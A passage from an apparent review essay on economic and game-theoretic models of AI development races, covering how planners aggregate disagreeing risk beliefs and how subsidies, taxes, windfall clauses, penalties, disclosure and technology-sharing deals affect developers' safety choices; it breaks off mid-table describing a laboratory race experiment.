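If actor 1 is right, actor 2's mistaken alarm raises actor 1's expected payoff from 4.5 to 6.7 and lowers actor 2's from 4.5 to 4.0. But the same mistake would help both actors if they shared it. If both believed the risk was 2 percent, neither would adopt and each would keep its payoff of 6, even if the belief were false.

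### Strategic versions by other authors

Most extensions of Jones's model keep its single decision-maker. For example, harsimony's LessWrong post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* assumes that society can decide collectively, which harsimony calls "a big if". The closest strategic version is Currie's draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), which combines Jones's model of growth and risk with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Two teams each choose how much AI to use, the leader starts with an advantage, and the loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption.

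In the main example, the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, and the leader's advantage equals 1.8 years of AI use. To overtake, the follower must add 1.8 years' worth of risk, or about 1.8 percent. A lone society would stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. At that point, the follower would lose only half as much from the added risk as it would gain by winning. The leader therefore keeps going until everyone is rich enough that a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption, when the follower no longer wants to overtake.

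The race winner uses AI for about 140 years, compared with 40 at the social optimum, which lowers the chance of survival from 67 percent to 25 percent. (The draft prints these as 0.67 and 0.25 percent.) The winner's expected wellbeing is 4.9, compared with 6 with no AI and 6.7 at the optimum. By the thesis's formulas, a team that lost to a rival that stopped at 40 years would have an expected wellbeing of about 6.5, so each team would do better to concede to such a rival than to win this race.

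In Currie's model, a 3.6-year lead removes the problem, because the follower gives up even if the leader stops at the optimum. But no lead would help in the two-actor calculation above, where both actors' AI use adds to the risk.

Currie assumes that both teams hold the same beliefs, and suggests that a more dangerous technology can sometimes lead to a better outcome, provided the teams know about the danger. But Currie warns that one team may badly underestimate it.

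### When both sides want a race for opposite reasons

Approving whatever all the actors want, which economists call the Pareto principle, can fail as a way for a planner to avoid judging beliefs. The following example shows why.

Two actors can either pause and get 45 each, or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. Each actor thinks it would have an 80 percent chance of winning in that case, so it expects 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 53 from racing and prefers to race.

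The two actors' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 160 percent, so they cannot both be right. Under any shared belief about who would win, the race is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 55 to them together, and the pause is worth 90. With even odds, each would expect 27.5 from racing.

The agreement to race is a case of spurious unanimity, the problem Kurata and Nakamura illustrate with two politicians. The term comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which circulated from 1997 and was published in 2015. Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring this about. Others treasure it and expect the bridge to change very little. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason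 to build the bridge.

The argument is that a preference is not in itself a reason. The planner can rely only on the reasons behind people's preferences, and here those reasons contradict each other. The planner may still support the bridge, but can't justify it by the agreement alone. The argument holds even if everyone is rational. An obituary of the philosopher and economist, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to an AI race, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

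One possible fix is to respect a unanimous preference only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the idea with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he is more than 83 percent sure of winning. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. If they held similar beliefs about who would win, at least one would refuse to fight.

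Earlier work found that a planner who is rational in the usual sense and always follows unanimous preferences cannot combine people's differing beliefs and tastes. Mongin explains that such a planner must copy one person's probabilities or values, or else fall into contradiction. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that a weaker condition avoids this problem by requiring the planner to follow unanimous preferences only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The planner's values must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1.

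In the race example, equal weights give each actor a 50 percent chance of winning, and the planner prefers the pause. Unequal weights would change the odds of winning but not the combined total of 55, so the planner would still prefer the pause.

### Two tests that avoid choosing a belief

The weighted average requires the planner to settle on one probability. Economists have also proposed tests that do not.

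Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a condition to the Pareto principle. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is at least one shared belief under which everyone would still prefer it. A bet between two people who disagree about next year's oil price fails this test, because no shared belief would make both want it. An investment in a start-up whose founder thinks success is 90 percent likely and whose investor thinks it is 30 percent likely passes, because the deal would suit both of them even if they shared the founder's belief.

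The race passes the test, even though it resembles the oil bet. If both actors believed that the odds of winning were even and the risk of catastrophe was below 3.3 percent, both would prefer to race. Neither believes this, but the test allows any shared belief. The race fails only if the shared belief must keep the 15 percent risk on which they already agree. Each actor would then need at least a 71 percent chance of winning to prefer the race, and two actors cannot both have that chance under the same belief.

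Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend the wide choice of beliefs by arguing that if people disagree, at least one is wrong, and all of them may be wrong even about what they agree on. They admit that a mere bet would pass the test if one added a far-fetched possibility in which the trade brings everyone eternal bliss. A planner who used the test for AI would therefore have to decide which hopes were too remote to count. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't have a single probability in mind, which probably describes many people thinking about AI.

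*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) illustrates a different approach with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. They disagree about what a pillow is stuffed with, and each is 90 percent sure he is right, so they bet $100. To find out, they must cut the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose the $50 they spend on the new pillow.

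Their "belief-neutral" criterion treats as reasonable every belief held by someone involved and every weighted average of those beliefs. One option is better than another if it gives higher total welfare under every reasonable belief. The pause therefore beats the race by 90 to 55. The no-betting test doesn't rank the pause above the race, even when it rejects the race, because both actors prefer to race. The belief-neutral criterion overrules the actors' preferences on the assumption that the planner knows at least one of them has a distorted belief.

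The comparison above gives both actors equal weight, but another version of the criterion does not depend on the weights. Under actor 1's belief, the race is worth 53 to actor 1 and 2 to actor 2. A pause in which actor 2 paid 20 to actor 1 would give them 65 and 25, so both would be better off. The same works in reverse under actor 2's belief, and some such payment exists for every belief in between. This version requires the actors to be able to make such payments, which may be hard for rival states.

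### When they disagree about the danger itself

Disagreement about who will win is relatively easy to handle, because one actor's gain is the other's loss. Suppose instead that both accept even odds of winning, but actor 1 puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and actor 2 puts it at 30 percent. If the risk is p, the race is worth

100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p

to the two together. This is 97 under actor 1's belief and 10 under actor 2's. The race beats the pause, worth 90, only if the risk is below 3.3 percent. Since the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of that line, the belief-neutral criterion is silent. The no-betting test is silent too, because the actors no longer want the same thing. Actor 1 expects 48.5 from racing and actor 2 expects 5.

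Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this gap with a variation on the pillow example. If Bob thinks the pillow contains poison, cutting it open could benefit the public, so the bet looks worthwhile under his belief but wasteful under Joe's. When their criterion gives no answer, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. If either actor can start an AI race alone, following this advice would leave the decision to whichever actor is less worried.

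The criterion can sometimes settle a choice even when actors disagree about the danger. In the two-actor version of Jones's model, actor 1 believes the yearly risk is 1 percent and actor 2 believes it is 2 percent. If only actor 1 uses AI, their total welfare is 10.7 under the first belief and 7.2 under the second, compared with 12 if neither uses it. The planner can therefore reject actor 1's AI use without deciding which belief is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues propose judging harm to others by the beliefs of the person who causes it. By actor 1's own estimate, its AI use raises its own welfare by 0.7 and lowers actor 2's by about 2.

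When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the planner needs a way to choose a probability. The table applies four ways to estimates of 1 and 30 percent.

| Estimate used | Risk | Total from racing | Total from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1's | 1% | 97 | 90 |
| Median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites | 5% or 10% | 85 or 70 | 90 |
| Equal average of the two actors' | 15.5% | 53.5 | 90 |
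| Actor 2's, as the worst case | 30% | 10 | 90 |

If the planner averages the actors' estimates, it prefers the pause unless it gives actor 1's estimate more than 92 percent of the weight. The theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler doesn't determine the weights, but in this example a wide range of weights gives the same answer.

A more serious objection is that averaging can throw away evidence. Mongin describes an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say no, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say no, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is even. Both people believe it is probably odd, so no average of their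 beliefs would reach the right conclusion.

The same can happen with AI risk. Suppose two developers start with an estimate of 5 percent, and each privately finds independent evidence that raises its estimate to 15 percent. The average of their estimates is 15 percent, but someone who had all the evidence would estimate the risk at 37 percent. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition can even contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their information. Getting developers to share what they know may therefore matter more than finding the right weights.

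**Expert estimates.** Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner exclude a belief it knows to be wrong. If the planner accepted only risk estimates between 5 and 10 percent, the criterion would favour the pause. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, drawing on Robert Aumann, point out that it makes sense to consult experts about probabilities but not about one's own tastes.

This works less well if the experts disagree as much as the actors do. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) begins with such a disagreement, in which some experts expect AI to bring great benefits, for example in medicine, while others fear human extinction. The survey medians are also general estimates, whereas the planner needs the risk from one particular race compared with one particular pause. A panel that excluded every estimate below 3.3 percent would in effect have made the decision itself.

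A cautious planner can judge each option by the most pessimistic reasonable belief. A less extreme rule gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case. Under this rule, the planner in the example would choose the pause if the worst case had more than 8 percent of the weight.

The difficulty is that one very pessimistic person can determine the outcome. Kurata and Nakamura propose a condition that limits this when people hold ranges of probabilities. Whichever belief is picked from each person's range, the planner's own range must include some weighted average of the beliefs picked. If actor 1's range is 1 to 3 percent and actor 2's is 20 to 30 percent, the planner cannot consider 30 percent alone, because its range must include at least one value between 3 and 20 percent. It could still base its decision on the worst value in its range.

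Mudekereza also finds that a planner who fears that everybody's beliefs may be distorted, and who follows a fairly standard unanimity condition, ends up adopting one person's belief and ignoring all the averages. Such a planner regards an average as a statistical artefact that nobody has good reason to believe. Caution about error can therefore produce the dictatorship that theories of aggregation were meant to avoid. A cautious planner must also consider the risks of pausing. The worst-case rule would choose the race if somebody credibly feared that pausing would leave the two actors with a total below 10.

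The planner could instead require consent, allowing a race only if everyone exposed to the danger agrees to it. Actor 2 expects to lose 40 by racing, so it would want at least that much in compensation. Actor 1 could not pay this because it expects to gain only 3.5. The consent rule therefore blocks the race, and no one has to decide how large the risk is. The rule would also block a race that was in fact safe, as vetoes do in Bostrom and colleagues' account of the unilateralist's curse.

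Consent does not protect against shared overconfidence. When each actor thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning, both would gladly have agreed to race. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest a procedure for large financial deals that could help. The parties would have to show a regulator one set of probabilities under which none of them loses. If the two developers had to present a single forecast that included the 15 percent risk they agreed on, they could not justify their race.

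The people who decide may also not represent those who bear the risk. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think the case for limiting bets is especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money, because these institutions can't rely on the usual defence that people may act on their own beliefs. The same is true of a company or government that risks other people's lives.

### Whose losses count

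So far the planner has counted only the two actors. Suppose bystanders would also lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from the race. The race then beats the pause only if the risk is below 0.77 percent. Even under actor 1's estimate of 1 percent, the total from racing falls from 97 to 87. The belief-neutral criterion, which could not rank the race and the pause before, now favours the pause even though the actors still disagree about the risk. It would do so for any loss to bystanders above 700.

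The race would again be better under actor 1's estimate if faster AI gave bystanders benefits worth just over 3 more than they would get under a pause. A planner who counts bystanders' losses but leaves out their possible gains has largely assumed that the pause is better.

Population size cancels out in Jones's original model because everyone shares both the growth and the danger. Once some people face the danger without getting the growth, population size matters. Consider a country with 4 percent of the world's population that keeps all the growth from its AI. If it considered only its own people, it would start using the AI at any yearly risk below 1.67 percent. A planner who weighted everyone in the world equally would allow this only below 0.067 percent, or one chance in 1,500 each year.

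That figure treats every life as equally valuable, whereas wellbeing in Jones's formula rises with consumption. With log utility, a person who consumes a tenth of the American average has a wellbeing of 3.7, compared with 6 for someone at the average, so a planner who used the formula worldwide would count the poorer person's death as a smaller loss. Many people would reject this. To avoid it, the planner has to give poorer people extra weight, which is a value judgment that evidence on AI risk cannot settle.

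Counting later generations also leaves the acceptable risk unchanged in Jones's model, because they enjoy the higher consumption forever if humanity survives. If they would eventually become just as rich without the early use of AI, however, they would gain nothing from it but still lose everything in an extinction. Counting one such generation, as large as the present one, halves the highest acceptable yearly risk, from 1.67 to 0.83 percent for a lone actor and from 0.83 to 0.42 percent for the planner with two actors. Counting ten would reduce the planner's limit to less than 0.08 percent.

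The methods for combining beliefs and values don't specify how many generations to include. The planner in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's model adds up the values of a society's members, so people outside the society count only as much as its members care about them. A planner that includes future people in their own right must decide what they would want, because they have no beliefs to average and cannot give consent.

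## Choosing whom to subsidise, tax or inform

A government that wants safer AI, or a company that sells computing power, can often favour one developer over another. An earlier example suggests that favouring the developer less worried about catastrophe can reduce risk more and cost less. In it, two actors would lose 100 and 20 in a catastrophe, and each spends on safety until its own system's risk falls to 2/L, where L is its loss. If a government pays half of an actor's safety bill, that actor brings its risk down to 1/L instead. The subsidy lowers the risk from the more concerned actor's system from 2 to 1 percent at a cost to the government of 3.0, and the risk from the less concerned actor's system from 10 to 5 percent at a cost of 1.4.

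Most help is less targeted. Developers can use compute to make a system safer or more powerful, and a supplier that discounts compute usually can't control how they use it. Jensen and colleagues study this problem.

### From compute to safety and performance

In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

performance = B · X_p^β

odds of a safe outcome = A · X_s^α / performance^t

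B and A measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents β and α set how fast the results grow with compute, so with a β of 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. The exponent t is the safety tax, written θ in the paper. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the performance of neural networks has tended to grow this way with compute. They acknowledge that there is far less evidence that safety does.

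A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs each developer d on top of the lost prize. If σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and r is the price of compute, a developer expects

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

This version applies when every developer can cause a disaster, so σ is the product of their chances of staying safe. If only the winner can cause one, the total risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning.

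Helping a careful developer win reduces the risk of disaster directly only if the winner's system is the only one that can cause it. Suppose a careful developer's system carries a 10 percent risk and a careless developer's carries 40 percent. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the total risk is 25 percent when the odds are even and 20 percent when the careful developer wins two times out of three. If either system can cause one, the total risk is 46 percent, whoever wins.

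The model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so Jensen and colleagues test each claim numerically. They choose a limited set of parameter values, find the equilibrium for each, and accept the claim if it holds for all of them. They describe the results as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

### One price for everyone, or a discount for one

If the developers are identical and pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes them safer only when t is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and t is 2. A developer that buys four times as much compute for both purposes doubles its performance but halves its odds of a safe outcome, so a tax on compute would reduce the danger. If t were below 1, making compute cheaper would reduce the danger instead.

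A supplier that can charge different prices has the more drastic option of giving one developer a large discount. If d is above zero, a large enough discount makes disaster as unlikely as the supplier wishes. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then put its cheap compute into safety. In the extreme, it resembles the cautious public developer discussed earlier.

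This result depends on a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake, because the favoured developer would then have a reason to keep pushing ahead. The result is also of little use to a government considering ordinary subsidies, because a small discount can raise the risk before a larger one lowers it.

When one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance, the choice of whom to subsidise depends on the safety tax, t. If every developer can cause a disaster and t is low, it is better to subsidise the less productive one, because narrowing the gap gives it less reason to neglect safety. If t is high, it is better to subsidise the more productive one, because a larger lead eases the competitive pressure on it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive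 developer is better unless performance makes safety much easier. But in the case Jensen and colleagues illustrate, giving no subsidy is best when t is high.

### Whether to help the more worried developer

A developer is safety-conscious in the earlier sense if it believes that A is low. Jensen and colleagues find that helping such a developer is reliably better only if both its rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster.

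Favouring the careful developer helps more when the two developers' risks differ widely, as in the example with 10 and 40 percent. If the careless developer's risk were 12 percent instead of 40, giving the careful one a two-thirds chance of winning would lower the total risk only from 11 to 10.7 percent. The rival would also react, and if falling behind led it to cut corners until its risk reached 13 percent, the total would be back at 11. A developer that is behind may well react like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

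If concern instead means a higher disaster cost d, helping the less concerned developer is often better. The table shows one case, calculated from the model's equations. Every developer can cause a disaster, α and β are 0.5, t is 1, and a developer that divides its compute equally has odds of 10 to 1 of staying safe. For one developer, d is twice the value of the prize, and for the other it equals the value of the prize.

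| Who gets compute at half price | Risk from the more worried developer's system | Risk from the less worried developer's system | Total risk | More worried developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.7% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 46% |
| The more worried developer | 6.6% | 8.8% | 14.8% | 54% |
| The less worried developer | 6.6% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 38% |

A discount for the more worried developer pressures its less worried rival into giving up some safety to keep up. The worried developer was already fairly safe, so it cannot add enough safety to make up for this. A discount for the less worried developer gives it a lead, which lets it add safety, and the worried developer does not reduce its own safety when it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues give the same explanation.

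The differences in the table are small, and other parameter values can reverse them. When the safety tax is high, helping the more worried developer can be better, for instance if safety work is very productive. In one of the paper's examples where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the less worried developer is better only if the safety tax is modestly high.

A supplier would also have to know how worried each developer is. In the model, everyone knows everyone else's beliefs, but a developer that wanted cheap compute could pretend to be more or less worried than it is. Jensen and colleagues leave hidden preferences to later work. They also suggest studying discounts that require a developer to commit to a certain level of safety, which would partly solve the problem because the developer's attitude would matter less.

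### Which instruments work on an unconcerned developer

Other instruments act on different parts of the payoff, and their effect depends on why a developer is unconcerned. The developer may accept that catastrophe is possible but have little to lose from it, or may see no danger at all.

| Instrument | What it changes | If the developer has little to lose | If the developer sees no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
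| Cheaper compute | The cost of safety and of performance | Often a better target than a worried rival | Buys mostly performance |
| Sharing the winner's gains | The gap between winning and losing | Can gain by agreeing | Refuses |
| Penalties for unsafe conduct | The speed gained by cutting corners | Works | Works |
| Tax on use | The cost of adopting | Works, at a higher rate | Works, at a still higher rate |
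| Revealing capabilities | Beliefs about the chance of winning | Depends on the gap | Depends on the gap |
| Sharing technology | The reward for leaving the race | Works if it is far enough behind | Works if it is far enough behind |

A common limit on speed would avoid the choice of whom to favour, but somebody would have to agree on it and enforce it.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, makes losing an AI race less bad compared with winning it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also examines whether companies would want to sign one.

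In the earlier case, enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a one-in-two chance of disaster. If the companies regard money going to the chosen causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the smallest pledge that makes the leader choose complete safety is 62.5 percent of the prize. This pledge reduces the value of a safe win by a quarter but removes the chance of disaster, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, on a scale where a safe win without a pledge is worth 1.

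The clause can also benefit companies that would lose nothing in a disaster except the prize. Their enmity is 1, and without a pledge, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. A pledge of 71 percent brings complete safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.71.

A leader that saw no danger would refuse to sign, because it would prefer a sure prize of 1 to the 0.75 it would keep in the first case. Since the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, one such company can block it. A leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway has no reason to sign either.

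The companies are more willing to sign when they see more danger. Suppose they must decide before anyone knows who is ahead. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2 (the range of abilities in Armstrong and colleagues' model), they would rather pledge the whole prize to causes they dislike than race, as long as they consider those causes no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. With five companies and an enmity of 1, the limit is about 93 percent.

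### Penalties and rewards for conduct

Penalties apply whether or not a developer agrees to them or fears a catastrophe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race of many rounds in which each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and take time, so a developer that ignores them moves s times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating a best response.

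When the final prize is much larger than the profits along the way, the model identifies a range of risk in which regulation is useful:

1 − 1/s < probability of disaster < 1 − 1/(3s)

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the range is a 33 to 78 percent risk of disaster. Within this range, developers would do better if all were safe, but carelessness spreads because a careless developer always beats a careful one to the prize. Above it, developers learn to be safe without help. Below it, faster development is better for everyone in the model, despite the disasters.

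In the paper, careful developers punish careless ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. This slows both developers. If both lose the same amount of speed, and that amount is at least the careless developer's full speed, neither finishes while they face each other. With a large enough prize, careful conduct then spreads throughout the range in which it is better for everyone.

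Below the range, punishment that strong slows useful innovation without a corresponding gain in safety, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem, and in several scenarios they make development both safe and faster. For a technology that could cause catastrophe, though, faster development may not be an advantage, because safety research may need the time.

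The 33 percent boundary is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it. If it harmed others too, careful development would be better for everyone even if the probability of disaster were much lower.

Enforcement is the other weakness. Han and colleagues note that national sovereignty made agreements on climate, timber and fisheries hard to enforce. Jensen and colleagues add that a country may regulate too little to help its own developers beat foreign ones. Domestic rules also need consequences for violations, but the White House Accord sets no penalties.

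A regulator may not have to reach every developer. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model a similar race on networks where each developer competes only with its neighbours. When all developers have four neighbours, the results hardly change. When a few have many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes less common under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that carefully targeting a minority could move the whole population towards safety. This would favour starting with the most connected companies, whatever their concern about disaster, although developers in the model differ in their connections and not in that concern.

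### Taxing or delaying adoption

If a developer cannot undo a harmful use of AI, a regulator has a reason to act before the harm appears. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

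In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so after 20 such years the probability falls to about 8 percent. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one.

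If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When the damage would exceed what the technology produces, faster progress calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage would be smaller than that, faster progress calls for quicker adoption.

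Companies adopt too soon because they count only part of the damage. A yearly tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the company leaves out:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)/(ρ − g) × output

Here μλ is the probability that the disaster arrives this year, η is the chance of being stuck, δ and γ are the social and private damage as multiples of output, ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate. If the damage would be four times output and the company would bear half of it, the paper's inputs for the slower-growing technology give a tax that starts at 71 percent of output and falls to 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster.

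The tax is higher for a less concerned company. If the company would bear only a quarter of the damage, the starting rate is 107 percent. In the model, companies and the regulator agree on the probability of disaster. But by the same reasoning, a company that sees no danger would need an even higher tax, because the tax would have to provide all of its incentive to be careful. Companies owe this tax before anything goes wrong, unlike the penalty for unsafe deployment in Tan's liability condition.

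A single tax rate for all sectors works less well. It delays every company, but those that would bear the least of the damage themselves still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They recommend a "regulatory sandbox" when the most harmful uses are also the most attractive to companies. The sandbox bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, and lets the others use it freely. They prove that some sandbox always improves on doing nothing, and find that combining a sandbox with a tax generally works better than either alone.

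*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) derives a different kind of sandbox for cases where the developer privately learns about the harms as it works. The policy with the best guaranteed result puts no extra tax on research up to a fixed quota and then stops it. Below the quota, the developer stays as responsive as possible to what it discovers. This seems better suited to a developer that would act on bad news than to one that would ignore it, since only the quota would restrain the second.

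The case for delay depends on society learning about the danger while it waits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, waiting teaches them less, and trials in a few sectors may be better. The model also leaves out any race between competitors, so in the model a company that pays the tax does not lose the market to a foreign rival that pays nothing. A government worried about such a rival would find the tax much harder to keep.

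### Revealing who is ahead

Publishing developers' capabilities leaves the prize and the losses as they are, but changes what each developer believes about its chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' race so that the highest score (capability minus safety level) does not always win. A state's chance of beating a rival is

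1/(1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures decisiveness. Two equally capable states with the same safety level each win half the time. If one of them cuts its safety level by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent of the time when m is 10.

Disclosure can make a close race more dangerous, but states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, a government would do best to reveal capabilities early.

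Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with history. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik's launch in 1957 was a public demonstration in a close race, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. The missile case fits the model imperfectly because much of the danger came from the number of weapons rather than careless development, a distinction they draw themselves.

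Disclosing a rival's capability does not reveal how much it fears a disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the harm from a disaster differ between states and find that the race becomes safer as the average harm rises. A more fearful state also chooses less safety against a less fearful rival than against an equally fearful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disaster more than autocracies do, but the evidence they cite is about casualties in war.

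This is a single race, in which a state cannot respond to what it sees. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and seeing a rival's progress usually makes restraint easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information would play a different role if states could make agreements. The danger they identify is greatest when a government reveals that a race is close but offers the competitors no way out of it.

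### Technology in return for leaving the race

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a deal to stop the race. The laggard stops its own research into the most powerful kind of AI, and the leader shares less advanced discoveries with it. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on something older, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes.

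If the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard stops doing research, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is sure to finish first. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is testing new systems. But this deal often works only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and would stop sharing.

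Paying the laggard in cash is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. After a single large payment, the laggard could start racing again. With regular payments, the leader's advantage grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would rather race while it can, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

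A laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal to share technology even if it does not fear accidents, because free technology is worth more to it than a small chance of winning. The leader's concern can matter more. Stafford and Trager find that a leader with a very large lead will keep sharing only if the accidents the laggard would otherwise cause are costly enough. They give both sides the same accident costs, but their result suggests that an unconcerned leader would be the first to abandon the deal.

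The deal can still work when the leader and the laggard cannot fully observe each other. Even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may not find cheating worthwhile when the final breakthrough is far off or accidents are very harmful. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule instead.

The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return. The final treaty of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. How much the treaty contributed to this is uncertain, because alliances also protected many of the others.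 Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek weapons, although one of the studies also found that joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

An AI leader may find it harder to tell what it could safely share from what would help a rival catch up. The model also assumes that the final breakthrough cannot cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause one, with a risk of 30 percent if the leader wins and 10 percent if the laggard wins. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, the overall risk is 24 percent. A deal that guaranteed the leader's win would raise the risk to 30 percent unless it also made the leader more careful.

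## Checking the models against experiments and conduct

Researchers can test these models against laboratory experiments and the conduct of developers and governments. In an experiment, researchers set the risk and the prize, but players have only a few pounds at stake. Developers and governments face the real stakes, but outsiders can only infer what they believe from what they say and do.

### People in a two-company race

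Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe the main laboratory test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

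At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player's actual probability was that maximum multiplied by the share of its choices that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

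The table shows what players expect to earn if each makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
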